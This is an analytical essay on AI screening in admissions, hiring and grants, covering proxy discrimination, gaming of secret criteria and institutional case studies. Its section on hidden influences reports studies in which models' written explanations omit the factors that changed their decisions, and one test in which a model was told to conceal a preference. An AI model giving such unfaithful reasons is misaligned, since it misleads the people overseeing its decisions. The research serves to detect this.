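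In an example from Bell and colleagues, one commissioner refused a man parole and said that the man disputed part of his offence. At a later hearing, another commissioner released him and said that he didn't dispute it, though the man's account had not changed. Perhaps the first commissioner had decided to refuse him for some other reason and interpreted his account to fit.

For this reason, the team relies mainly on facts, such as the date of the last rule violation or whether the prisoner hired a lawyer, rather than on the commissioner's explanation. It doesn't claim to reproduce anyone's thoughts. This is a good but partial answer, because the analysis can still go wrong if an important fact is missing from the data. For example, a transcript doesn't show what the prisoner looks like. If commissioners favour well-groomed men, and those men also tend to complete more programmes, a model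 built from transcripts will overestimate the programmes' effect on decisions.

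## Whether models learn the criteria or stand-ins for them

When a model attributes the effect of good grooming to prison programmes, it is using programmes as a proxy, a feature that stands in for another, correlated factor. Any model trained on past decisions can do this, and it matters most when the hidden factor is one the institution shouldn't be using, such as race. A prompted model's preferences, which come from its earlier training, can also depend on proxies.

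### How a model finds a proxy

Suppose a university has 1,000 applicants of equal merit, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Its admissions panel is prejudiced and accepts 50% of group A but only 30% of group B. The university deletes group membership from every file and trains a model to imitate the panel's decisions. The files still show where each applicant went to school. In group B, 80% went to schools on the east side of the city, compared with 10% of group A. The east-side schools are as good as the others.

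| School | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Accepted by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| East side | 80 | 160 | 88 of 240 (36.7%) |
| Elsewhere | 720 | 40 | 372 of 760 (48.9%) |

The panel paid no attention to schools. But two-thirds of the east-side applicants belong to group B, so a smaller share of them got in. A model that gives east-side applicants a 36.7% chance and everyone else a 48.9% chance predicts the panel's decisions better than one that ignores schools, so training produces a model that uses schools.

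If the university accepts next year's applicants at those rates, it will take 47.7% of group A and 39.1% of group B. The model has kept 8.6 points of the panel's 20-point gap, even though its data didn't include anyone's group. It also harms applicants the panel didn't. An applicant from group A who went to an east-side school had a 50% chance of admission with the panel and has a 36.7% chance with the model.

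The result is worse if the university ranks applicants by score and fills its 460 places from the top. All the places then go to applicants from schools elsewhere, who include 90% of group A and 20% of group B. The university accepts about 54% of group A and 12% of group B, a gap twice the panel's. Real applicants differ in merit, so the school they attended would seldom decide every place, but a small difference in scores can still produce a large difference in outcomes.

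How much of the gap survives in the scores depends on how closely the feature tracks the group:

gap kept = original gap × r²

Here r is the correlation between belonging to group B and having gone to an east-side school. It is about 0.66, so r² is 0.43, and the model keeps 43% of the 20 points, or 8.6. More features make this worse. If the files contained a second feature as closely tied to the group as the school is, and otherwise unrelated to the school, the model would keep 12.5 points. With three such features it would keep 15.4. A real application has hundreds of details, and together they may identify the group almost perfectly.

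This is why leaving a protected trait out of the files doesn't solve the problem, as St George's showed. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites earlier research showing that hiring tools can disadvantage a protected group even after their developers have excluded the trait, and that the wording of short professional biographies reveals gender.

Dialect can also be a proxy for race. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models judge the writers of tweets in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English. The models' bias grew when they compared the two directly, as a model does when it chooses between two candidates. Deleting a column headed "race" wouldn't remove this proxy, because an employer can't take the dialect out of a cover letter without rewriting it.

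### What the remedies cost

Deleting the group helped somewhat in the invented case, as long as the university didn't rank people by score. Deleting the school as well would remove the rest of the gap, because nothing else in those files is connected with the group. In real files, many other details are connected with the group, and the university has good reason to consider some of them. For example, working twenty hours a week in her family's shop shows that an applicant is responsible, but it also suggests that her family isn't rich.

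Another remedy is to leave the group in the training data. The model can then learn directly that the panel accepted 50% of one group and 30% of the other, so the school adds nothing to its predictions. The university then scores every new applicant as if they came from group A, and the gap disappears. But the university must record everyone's group and train on it, which raises its own legal questions. The method would also fail if the panel had been prejudiced against east-side schools themselves, because the model would learn that prejudice and scoring everyone as group A would not remove it.

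The university could instead adjust the final scores until both groups have the same acceptance rate. This works whatever caused the gap. But it means treating two people with identical files differently because of their group, and erasing any difference in acceptance rates that the university thought was justified.

Deleting a trait can have the opposite effect if the institution had been using it in a group's favour. Earlier research on the selective university that Lee and colleagues studied found that removing race from the models that ranked applicants made the top-ranked group less diverse and hardly raised its academic merit. Removing race also made the results more arbitrary for most applicants.

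Choosing among these remedies requires knowing which factors the institution means to use, so this is where unwritten criteria cause the most trouble. If a university finds that its model marks down applicants from east-side schools, and its admissions readers have never said what they look for, the university may be unable to tell whether the model has copied a prejudice or a sound judgment about those schools.

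### Testing for influences a model doesn't mention

A language model can write out its reasoning before it decides, so one might hope to find its proxies by reading what it wrote. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether that works. They searched for factors that changed a model's decisions but that the model rarely gave as a reason. Earlier tests mostly began with a list of suspects such as race and gender, while this one generated its own list:

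1. Software sorts the applications into ten groups of similar files. A language model reads three files from each group and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see any decisions.
2. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and changes as little else as it can. A third model throws out factors whose two versions differ in other ways. In the hiring test it threw out 167 of 260.
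3. The model under test decides on both versions and explains itself. The researchers count the pairs in which its decision flipped. If the factor has no effect, about as many flips should go one way as the other.
4. The researchers drop any factor that the model cited as a reason in more than 30% of the flipped pairs. They test the others on more and more applications until the evidence is strong or a clear result looks unlikely. Because they are testing dozens of factors at once, they demand much stronger evidence for each than they would for one alone.

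The test covered seven models: GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3. Each model used 1,336 résumés to decide whom to interview for a software job, and ruled on 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented college applications.

The search found 52 unmentioned influences, and every model had at least one. Their average effect was 3.4 percentage points, within a range of 1.5 to 6.0. These are some of the larger ones:

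| Task | Model | Change to the application | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | Woman instead of man | +5.1 |
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | Fluent Spanish added | +4.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | Minority instead of majority ethnicity | +6.0 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Formal instead of casual writing | +4.4 |
| Admissions | QwQ-32B | Woman instead of man | +6.0 |
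| Admissions | Gemma 3 12B | Minority-sounding instead of white-sounding name | +5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest, without direct evidence, that developers may have overcorrected when training the models to avoid discrimination.

The Spanish result may involve a proxy, since the job didn't call for Spanish. In a test of four languages on four other models, adding Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points in each model, while French and German made little difference. If the effect came simply from knowing a second language, French should have helped too, so Spanish was probably partly a proxy for ethnicity. This evidence is tentative, because the test used only 200 pairs for each language and model.

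Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, to mean any systematic shift in decisions caused by a feature of the application. A lender might accept a model that favors formal writing but be much less comfortable with one that favors women. The researchers leave that judgment to whoever uses the method, and say that a detected factor is a reason to investigate, not a finding of discrimination.

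The method can miss a factor that the first model never proposes. It also leaves out influences that a model mentions, and these can be much bigger. In a follow-up test on hiring, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but it didn't count as hidden because the model cited it in 79% of its responses. To test the method, the researchers instructed one model to follow a preference and conceal it. The method caught 34 of 40 such preferences.

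### What a written reason is worth

In one pair of college applications, the student has top grades and an SAT score of 1130, founded a computer club and runs a lawn-care business. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the student when he was named Christopher Taylor, calling the score "a significant hurdle", but admitted the student when she was named Christina Taylor, suggesting that the score might not fully reflect her potential.

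Claude Sonnet 4 assessed a loan application from a janitor who said he earned $156,564 a year. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model treated the income as suspiciously high for a janitor, flagged possible fraud and refused the loan. When the application described him as African American, the model called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan.

Each of these explanations would look reasonable alone. An SAT score of 1130 is low for a selective college, and few janitors earn that much. A reader who saw only one version could check every statement in it without learning that the model treated the same fact differently in the other version.

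A single pair can mislead, so we can't say that gender decided the Taylor case. The researchers ran the models with some randomness, so a model could give different answers to the same file. Decisions flipped in 5–20% of pairs, and some flips went against the general trend. If 10% of pairs flip and the net effect is 3.4 points in favour of women, then 6.7% flip in favour of the woman and 3.3% in favour of the man.

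Randomness also makes the 30% threshold easier to pass than it looks, because when a decision flips by chance, the model has no hidden factor to mention. But chance flips can't explain the effect of ethnicity on Claude Sonnet 4's loan decisions. Even if a fifth of all pairs had flipped, a 6-point effect would mean that ethnicity caused at least 30% of the flips, but the model cited it in only 1.7% of them.

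Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve this. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model that had no such training, and found the same number of hidden influences on loan decisions in both. Grok 4.1 Fast's outputs were unusually explicit about demographics. One included the inference that an applicant called Shanice probably belonged to an underrepresented minority. Its loan decisions would describe an applicant's background as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The method counts that as a mention, so it would have dropped the factor even if the applicant's background had affected the decision.

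People also give reasons that didn't affect their decisions, as one of the California parole commissioners may have done, so it would be unfair to require perfect explanations from a model before using it. But an institution shouldn't treat those explanations as evidence of how the model decides. It can get better evidence by changing one detail in thousands of files and comparing the decisions. If the detail affected the decisions, the institution can then check whether the model's explanations mention it.

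### When principles conflict

A model may also weigh acceptable factors differently from the institution. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) found a way to measure this difference in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, a study of how developers train chatbots. Developers often show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict those choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The people choosing have wide discretion because the principles they are meant to apply often conflict or give no guidance.

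The researchers used two public, safety-related collections of such choices, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University (PKU). They chose 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair followed each principle better. In roughly 15–20% of pairs, at least two principles favoured different answers, so the person's choice showed which principle had taken priority.

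In admissions, the principles might be rewarding achievement and rewarding people who have overcome hardship. Suppose these favour different applicants in 100 pairs of files, and the readers choose the applicant with the harder life in 70 of them. Hardship then beats achievement 70% of the time. The researchers turned results like this into a single ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of many games. Each principle gets a weight w, and the chance that principle 1 beats principle 2 is

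1/(1 + e^(−(w₁ − w₂)))

A difference of 0.85 between the weights gives 70%. The method picks the weights that fit all the results best.

To compare a model with people, the researchers calculated the percentage of pairs of principles that the two ranked in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 0%, and a random ranking would score about 50%.

| Compared with the people's ranking | Anthropic data | PKU data |
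|---|---|---|
| Reward models the researchers trained on the people's choices | 14–21% | 16% |
| Language models before training with those reward models | 39–69% | 42–51% |
| The same language models afterwards | 44–71% | 48–52% |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 | 35–53% | 16–25% |

The reward models copied people's priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with them came no closer to those priorities. If this holds more widely, a university that wants a model to apply its readers' priorities may do better with a simple scoring model trained on the readers' choices than with a chatbot tuned to score well on that model.

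The results for the language models are less certain than those for the reward models. The two language models the researchers trained were small. One of them, Llama 3, went against the principles about two-thirds of the time on the Anthropic data even when no principles conflicted, which is worse than guessing. It may have been bad at answering the question. The study also asked the language models which answer they preferred and didn't examine the answers they would write themselves.

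Even when no principles conflicted, people chose against the principles 29% of the time in the Anthropic data and 14% in the PKU data. The reward models did so nearly as often. Some of this may be due to mistakes by GPT-4o, and some to good reasons that the 21 principles left out. In admissions, those reasons could be the unwritten criteria.

### What fills an unspecified criterion

A prompted model has to weigh factors that its instructions don't cover. For example, the prompt that Nghiem and colleagues used for college admissions didn't specify how much weight to give to being the first in one's family to go to college.

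Being a first-generation student multiplied the odds of admission by 1.9, 5.8 and 10.3 in the three models that didn't reject nearly everybody, with academic performance and other background held constant. An applicant who otherwise had a 20% chance would have a 32% chance with the first of these models and a 72% chance with the last. The shop worker, whose parents didn't go to college, would have a better chance with all three because of it, but by very different amounts.

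Real colleges seem to give this factor less weight. Those in the study that reported their priorities mostly said they "considered" it, while they rated grades as important or very important. First-generation students typically make up 15–25% of students at the most selective colleges. The comparison is loose, because the applicants in the study were invented and enrolment also depends on who applies and who accepts an offer. The disagreement between the models is firmer evidence. They had the same instructions and similar applicants, so the difference in weight must have come from the models themselves.

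According to the paper's abstract, asking for an explanation strengthened the models' preference for disadvantaged applicants, but the detailed results are more mixed. The effect of first-generation status shrank in all three models, from 10.3 to 7.2 in the most extreme case. The effect of a fee waiver grew in two models and shrank in the third.

The explanations also show the models using the criterion in a way few admissions offices would defend. When an applicant was not a first-generation student, the models counted that against them in 46% of the explanations. Nghiem and colleagues point out that holistic review isn't supposed to penalize strong applicants for a lack of hardship.

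Newer and larger models also have preferences of this kind, and many of these preferences seem to come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) had 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose between invented candidates for 177 occupations. The résumés stated each candidate's gender, race and disability status. The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without disabilities.

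For ten of these models, the researchers could also test a version from before post-training. Post-training made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large and more than doubled the penalty for disability. But the earlier versions hardly responded to qualifications either, and post-training led the models to give qualifications three to five times as much weight. So the demographic effects may have grown partly because the models became able to do the task at all.

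An employer that used one of these models might still discriminate less than before. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used experiments with human employers, in which Black applicants got 32% fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants got 41% fewer than others. The model would reduce or reverse those penalties, but it would also introduce preferences that nobody at the company had chosen.

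Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested ten open models, all released in 2025 or later, on jobs in 76 occupations. The résumés didn't give applicants' ages, but they did give graduation dates, which are a very good proxy for age. After post-training, the models were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, and eight of the ten had moved in that direction.

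The models also agreed with one another more. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and for particular combinations of race, gender and age it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Much of the agreement probably came from the models getting better at recognizing qualifications, which employers would welcome. But an older applicant who meets the same bias at every company can't escape it by applying somewhere else. Bone and colleagues contrast this with human employers, who have varied widely in how much they discriminate.

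Models don't always make the same choice when nobody has specified the criterion. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to act as a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one of two researchers. The researchers had the same academic rank but came from different countries. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the researcher from the Global South, mainly when their country was poorer. Two small models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, favoured the researcher from the Global North regardless of the countries' incomes.

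In a pilot, AlDahoul and colleagues sent the models one request at a time, and all five approved every request. The preferences appeared only when a model had to turn somebody down. A research funder that tested its model on one proposal at a time could therefore miss a preference that would affect who got funded.

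## Whether secret criteria prevent gaming

An institution that knows what its readers or its model reward still has to decide whether to tell applicants. The strategic reason for keeping the criteria secret is to prevent gaming, but secrecy doesn't always work and can make decisions worse.

### A cut-off of 70

Computer scientists study gaming as strategic classification, the problem of choosing a rule for sorting people who can change how they look in response to it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a college chose students by the number of books in their homes, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

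In one game-theoretic model, the institution publishes a rule, and each applicant then decides whether to spend money or effort to change what the institution sees. The institution does well if it makes the right decisions about applicants as they were before they changed anything.

Suppose a college wants applicants whose true score is at least 70. Each point takes one unit of effort to fake, and admission is worth 10 units to an applicant. If the college publishes a cut-off of 70, everyone with a true score of at least 60 can get in, by faking points if necessary, although an applicant at exactly 60 only breaks even.

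The college could raise the cut-off to 80. An applicant with a true score of 70 can then just manage to fake the other ten points, while one with 69 can't fake the eleven they would need. The college gets exactly the students it wanted with a public rule, but applicants between 70 and 79 now have to fake to get places they already deserved.

This works only if faking is equally hard for everyone. An applicant with a good coach might be able to add 20 points and reach 80 from a true score of 60. With the same effort, someone who finds each point four times as hard to fake could add only 5, and would need a true score of at least 75.

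### What hiding the rule changes

Now suppose the college leaves the cut-off at 70 but keeps it secret, and applicants think it could equally well be anywhere from 60 to 80. Each faked point raises an applicant's chance of admission by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5, but it still costs 1. So nobody fakes, and the college again gets the students it wanted.

Secrecy works less well if applicants know more about the rule. If they know that the cut-off is between 66 and 74, each faked point in that range is worth 1.25, so they gain by faking all the way to 74. Everyone whose true score is 64 or higher does so and gets in.

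Hiding which feature counts can also deter faking. If an applicant knows only that one of four features matters, she must either fake all four or pick one and probably waste her money. Either way, faking is worthwhile only if she is within 2.5 points of the cut-off. *U.S. News*, by contrast, published the weights in its ranking of law schools, including 20% for placing graduates in jobs, and some schools hired their own graduates to improve their rank. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) use that ranking as an example in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, which studies how uncertainty about rewards can reduce gaming.

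An institution can create uncertainty without keeping a secret. Suppose the college announces a lottery in which the chance of admission rises steadily from zero at a score of 60 to certainty at 80. Each faked point is again worth 0.5 and costs 1, so nobody fakes, even though everyone knows the rule. But the college admits some applicants who score in the sixties and rejects some who score in the seventies.

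Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study another public remedy, which is to give less weight to anything people can fake. In their model, applicants differ both in their natural level and in how good they are at gaming:

what the college sees = natural level + m × β × gaming ability

Here β is the weight the college gives to what it sees, and m is how easy that is to fake in general. A larger β makes people fake more, so the college learns less from what it sees. In one of the paper's examples, a college that keeps adjusting its rule to the latest data settles on a weight of 0.7. It would do better to commit to 0.6. Applicants would then fake less, and the data would become good enough to justify a weight of about 0.75, but the college would have to stick to 0.6 or the faking would return. If gaming ability is unrelated to natural level, the model's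 formulas imply that moving from 0.7 to 0.6 reduces the average squared error by about 9%.

Applicants in this model know how much weight the essay gets, so the result supports giving less weight to essays that are easy to fake, but it doesn't support keeping that weight secret. Secrecy could even reduce the benefit, because applicants who can't tell that the essay counts for little may keep polishing it as if it counted for a lot.

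### When secrecy hurts both sides

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) shows how an institution can make more errors by hiding a rule that it designed to withstand gaming. The paper calls this extra error the "price of opacity."

Suppose the college that raised its cut-off to 80 now keeps that number secret. It still expects applicants with true scores of 70 or more to fake their way to 80. If they all believe the cut-off is 79, those who need to fake will stop at 79, and the college will reject everyone whose true score is between 70 and 79. A one-point error does this much damage because people who fake tend to stop just where they think the cut-off is.

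Ghalme and colleagues tested the effect of secrecy on 20,222 loan applications to Prosper, a peer-to-peer lender, by simulating applicants who guessed the secret rule from other people's results. Secrecy raised the error rate by about 9 percentage points when applicants had seen few results, and still raised it by about 4 when they had seen 4,096. When applicants had seen few results, about half of the well-qualified ones who would have got a loan under a published rule didn't get one. In one case, a woman whose contacts had nearly all been refused concluded that she had to change her application. She changed it in the wrong way and lost a loan she would have got by leaving it alone.

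The gaming in this study was simulated. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy sometimes reduces error, as it did when the college kept its cut-off at 70 and applicants had almost no idea what it was. An institution that relies on secrecy therefore needs its applicants to know very little about the cut-off. If it expects them to game the rule anyway and has raised the cut-off to allow for that, it may do better to tell them what the cut-off is.

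### Faking and real improvement

Applicants who know a rule may also try to become what the institution wants. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, argue that not all effort to meet a rule is gaming, and work out when a rule can encourage the kind of effort its designer wants. If gaining a point takes 0.8 units of effort by studying and 1 unit by faking, a published cut-off of 70 gives everyone who starts between 57.5 and 70 a reason to study until they deserve a place. Hiding the cut-off would discourage them from studying.

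Whether people improve or fake improvement depends largely on which takes less effort. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people improve if doing so is easy enough, but when improvement is very hard, everyone who responds at all fakes it. Moving the cut-off changes who improves, who fakes and who does nothing, but not this general pattern.

The effect of publishing a criterion also depends on when applicants learn of it. A fourteen-year-old who hears that a college values long commitment can join the orchestra and stay in it, but a seventeen-year-old who first reads this on the application form can only describe her past differently. So a college worried about gaming could publish this criterion years ahead, when students would have to do what the college wants in order to meet it.

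The strategic case for keeping criteria secret is strongest for traits like remorse, which people can fake much more easily than they can acquire. A prisoner who knows that the parole board counts recent rule violations can stop breaking rules, but one who knows that it looks for remorse can rehearse it.

### Who finds out anyway

Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because rules leak and outsiders can learn them from results. In Germany, volunteers pooled their data to try to work out the secret formula of SCHUFA, the credit-scoring company.

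Some people can learn a college's unwritten admissions criteria with little effort. A former admissions reader who becomes a private consultant already knows them. A counsellor at a school that sends forty applicants a year to the same college sees all forty decisions, and can telephone someone there about the surprising ones. A young woman who works in her family's shop may be the first person from her school to apply, so she has very little to learn from. If consultants know the criteria and she doesn't, secrecy guards against gaming by the applicants who were least able to do it.

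The college may still get useful information when some applicants have had more help than others. A test can even become more useful to a university while becoming less fair to poorer students. *Stakes and Signals* studied similar students in Brazil who took the same test either to assess their school or to enter a top university. The score gap between richer and poorer students was wider when university places depended on the test, probably because richer students had prepared for it. But scores under those conditions also predicted university results better.

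### What automation changes

A committee's inconsistency gives its criteria some protection. Members change, get tired and disagree, so an outsider who studies their decisions gets only an imprecise picture of the rule. A fixed model applies the same rule to every file, and anyone who sees enough results can work out roughly which traits lead to a favorable decision. The consistency that supporters of imitation models value therefore makes the criteria harder to keep secret.

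Institutions may also share a model. If many employers buy the same screening system, an applicant who learns what it rewards can use that knowledge with all of them. In the example, raising the value of getting through from 10 to 20 makes it worthwhile to fake up to twenty points instead of ten. "Muddled Information" (Frankel and Kartik 2019) finds that as the stakes rise, what people show reveals more about their gaming ability and less about what they are naturally like. It also finds that letting another observer see the same information can make it less informative for those who already use it. An employer's screening could therefore become less accurate because its competitors bought the same system.

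An institution could change its model often or add some randomness, but it would give up part of the consistency that made the model attractive.

### Essays, cover letters and proposals written by AI

Language models have made faking much easier, at least in writing. The table shows the lowest true score an applicant can have and still get past a cut-off of 70 by faking, if the effort needed to fake a point falls from 1 to 0.25.

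| What applicants know about the cut-off | Faking costs 1 a point | Faking costs 0.25 a point |
|---|---|---|
| It is 70 | 60 | 30 |
| It is between 66 and 74 | 64 | 34 |
| It is between 60 and 80 | 70 (nobody fakes) | 40 |

Secrecy worked perfectly in the bottom row, but people thirty points below the standard now get in even though the criteria are secret. An applicant can also get a fluent, well-organized essay without knowing anything about a particular college's criteria.

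*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examines 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. The programme banned AI-written essays from 2023 onwards, but by 2025, 56% of applicants had submitted at least one that a commercial detector classified as mainly AI-written. The detector flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, so false alarms probably don't explain the figure. Essay quality rose, mostly in grammar, style and clarity.

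In 2023 and 2024, applicants to the programme who used AI were less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't. The estimated loss was about 3.5 percentage points for a typical user, or 6 points compared with applicants whose essays were equally good. The programme didn't screen for AI, so readers seem to have marked down essays that sounded like it. In a separate test, staff could often tell the difference, but about a third of the essays they thought were probably AI-written were human-written, according to a detector. Some applicants may therefore be losing places over a suspicion they are never told about. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (2026), Anderson, who teaches writing to low-income, first-generation applicants, calls on admissions offices to publish their policies on detecting AI.

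Cover letters have lost much of their value in hiring. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications on Freelancer.com, where many workers gained access to an AI cover-letter tool in April 2023. Before then, workers who tailored their letters to the job were more likely to hear back. After the tool arrived, that correlation fell by 52%, and employers relied more on workers' records on the platform.

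*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same platform to estimate what would happen if written applications revealed nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues found no change in the overall amount of hiring, which is consistent with the simulation, where total hiring fell only slightly and the main change was in who got the work.

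For research grants, the evidence is more mixed. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, looked for signs of AI writing in proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The same researcher's proposals were more similar to work the agency had recently funded when they showed more AI involvement. At the NIH, the chance of funding was 4 percentage points higher for proposals with high AI involvement than for those with low involvement, while at the NSF there was no clear difference. These are correlations, and researchers may use AI more on safer projects. But if AI does make proposals more like recently funded work, it helps applicants match a panel's habits even though nobody has told them what those habits are.

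### How institutions have responded

Duke University used to rate application essays from 1 to 5 as part of a 30-point scale, according to Inside Higher Ed. It stopped in 2024. Christoph Guttentag, the dean of undergraduate admissions, told The Duke Chronicle (2024) that the reasons were generative AI and admissions consultants. Readers still consider the essays. If they now give the essays less weight, Duke is doing roughly what Frankel and Kartik recommend. But without a score, applicants and perhaps Duke itself will find it harder to tell how much an essay counts.

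Tulane no longer requires its "Why Tulane?" essay, partly because of concerns about AI, according to the Turkish news report *Öğrenciler, Başvurularda Yapay Zeka Kullanmaya Devam Ediyor* (Kalaycı, 2026). The University of Pennsylvania has banned AI from recommendation letters. Isley and colleagues' master's programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing their results. Among funders, the NIH said in July 2025 that it would not treat proposals "substantially developed by AI" as applicants' original work, while the NSF encourages applicants to disclose AI use.

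Dropping an easily faked measure should reduce gaming when an institution has a fixed number of places. *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* finds that making a measure harder to game never backfires when people compete by rank for fixed places, but it can backfire when scores set prices such as wages or loan terms.

But the measures that remain favour some applicants over others. Cui and colleagues warn that relying on work history may help established workers at the expense of newcomers. In admissions, the essay gave the applicant who worked in her family's shop her best chance to explain her empty activities list.

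## What AI screening has done in admissions and grant review

Since the 2025–26 cycle, one person and one language model have done the initial scoring of each of the four short essays in a Virginia Tech application. Two people used to score each essay, according to the university's *FAQs*. Virginia Tech had 57,622 first-year applications for fall 2025, 10.2% more than the year before, for about 7,000 places. Its 200 essay readers had fallen behind, and students were waiting longer and longer for decisions.

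### Virginia Tech's second reader

Gecker (2025) reports in *After mass AI college-cheating freakout* that the university trained the model on past applicants' essays and the rubric for scoring them. The model therefore seems to imitate how readers apply a written rubric, a narrower task than imitating the university's admissions decisions.

People still make every admissions decision at Virginia Tech, and the university says the model only confirms a human reader's score. If the model's score and the reader's differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale, a second person reads the essay. Under the old system, two people scored each essay, and a third read it only if their scores differed by more than four points. A three-point difference now leads to another reading, which it didn't before.

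The new rule is stricter about disagreement, but it can't catch a mistake that the reader and the model share, which was the problem at St George's. If Virginia Tech's readers have long undervalued essays about ordinary jobs, a model that learned from those readers will tend to confirm a low score for an applicant who works in her family's shop.

The savings may also be smaller than they sound. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrolment management, told Gecker that the tool saves at least 8,000 hours and that a reader averages two minutes per essay. Four essays from each of 57,622 applicants make about 230,000 essays, so reading them all once takes about 7,700 hours. His estimate is close to that total, with no time subtracted for essays that go to a second person. If a fifth of the essays did, those readings would take about 1,500 hours.

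Virginia Tech says its researchers spent three years developing the model with the admissions office and tested it rigorously for accuracy and fairness, but its announcement gave no figures. The main reported benefit is speed. Espinoza expected to send decisions a month earlier than usual, and Bloomberg Law's *Colleges Are Letting AI Bots Help Make Decisions on Who to Admit* (2026) reported that AI was set to bring thousands of students faster decisions that year.

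The university could learn much more from its ordinary records, which should show how often the reader and the model disagree, whether they disagree more about some groups of applicants, and whose score the second person usually supports. To look for errors that the reader and the model share, it would also need to send another reader a random sample of the essays on which they agree.

### Grammar scores and video interviews

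The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill used AI to evaluate the grammar and writing style of applicants' essays. Many applicants and parents learned this from the student newspaper, *The Daily Tar Heel*, in January 2025 and complained loudly. The university then updated its website to say that AI programs provide "data points" about essays and transcripts, and that trained people evaluate every application comprehensively.

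Scoring grammar is closer to applying a rubric than to copying admissions decisions. But the website statement Gecker quotes doesn't include how much the data points count or any evidence that they help anyone choose students. The data points may also be less useful now that applicants can use a chatbot to write grammatically.

The California Institute of Technology has tried to find out what applicants know instead of how well they write. Applicants who submit a research project upload it to a chatbot, which interviews them about it on video, and faculty review the recording. The tool collects new evidence rather than copying past decisions, and according to Caltech, faculty do the judging. The interview is harder to fake than an essay because students have to answer questions about their work. Ashley Pallie, the admissions director, said it shows whether students can "claim this research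 intellectually". She also hopes to see some joy in the project, which seems to be a tacit criterion.

Caltech's approach seems the most promising of these for an institution with unwritten criteria, because it gives the people judging more evidence without asking them to define joy. It still needs testing, because a nervous student may look less joyful on video than one who has practised with a private consultant, and faculty could mistake this for a difference in passion.

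Other universities use AI for jobs that look more clerical. Georgia Tech introduced a tool to read transfer students' transcripts so that staff don't have to type in every course. Stony Brook University has been testing AI summaries of essays and recommendation letters that highlight facts for admissions officers to consider, such as a parent's death or caring for siblings at home. A summary could help the shop worker by mentioning her twenty hours a week. If it leaves them out and the officer doesn't open the essay, the model has affected the decision even though it didn't score any applicants.

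Espinoza said several colleges had contacted him about the essay reader but were waiting to see how people reacted. Colleges that fear a backlash have reason to say little about their tools, and outsiders then can't tell whether the tools work.

### GRADE at the University of Texas

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin had copied admissions decisions more directly. From 2013 it used a program called GRADE to help choose doctoral students. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, who built the program, described it in *AI Magazine* in 2014. They trained a statistical model on the department's past decisions to estimate how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant.

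The model used grades, test scores, the applicant's previous university and the wording of recommendation letters, among other things. Words such as "best" and "research" in a letter raised an applicant's score, while "good" and "class" lowered it. Presumably professors wrote that a student had been good in class when they had no stronger praise to give.

Reviewers could check the clear cases quickly and spend most of their time on borderline applicants. Waters and Miikkulainen reported that this cut reviewing time by at least 74%. They published far more about their system than Virginia Tech or Chapel Hill did when announcing theirs, but the time saved doesn't show whether the department chose better students. Reviewers' agreement with the scores wasn't independent evidence that the scores were right, because the reviewers could see them.

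The department stopped using GRADE in 2020, saying the system had become hard to maintain. Critics instead objected that a model trained on past admissions would favour the kinds of people the department had admitted before. The published time savings couldn't show whether they were right. An experiment like Lee and colleagues', in which officers saw randomly varied scores, would at least have shown how much the program influenced the committee.

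### How officials cancelled 1,400 humanities grants

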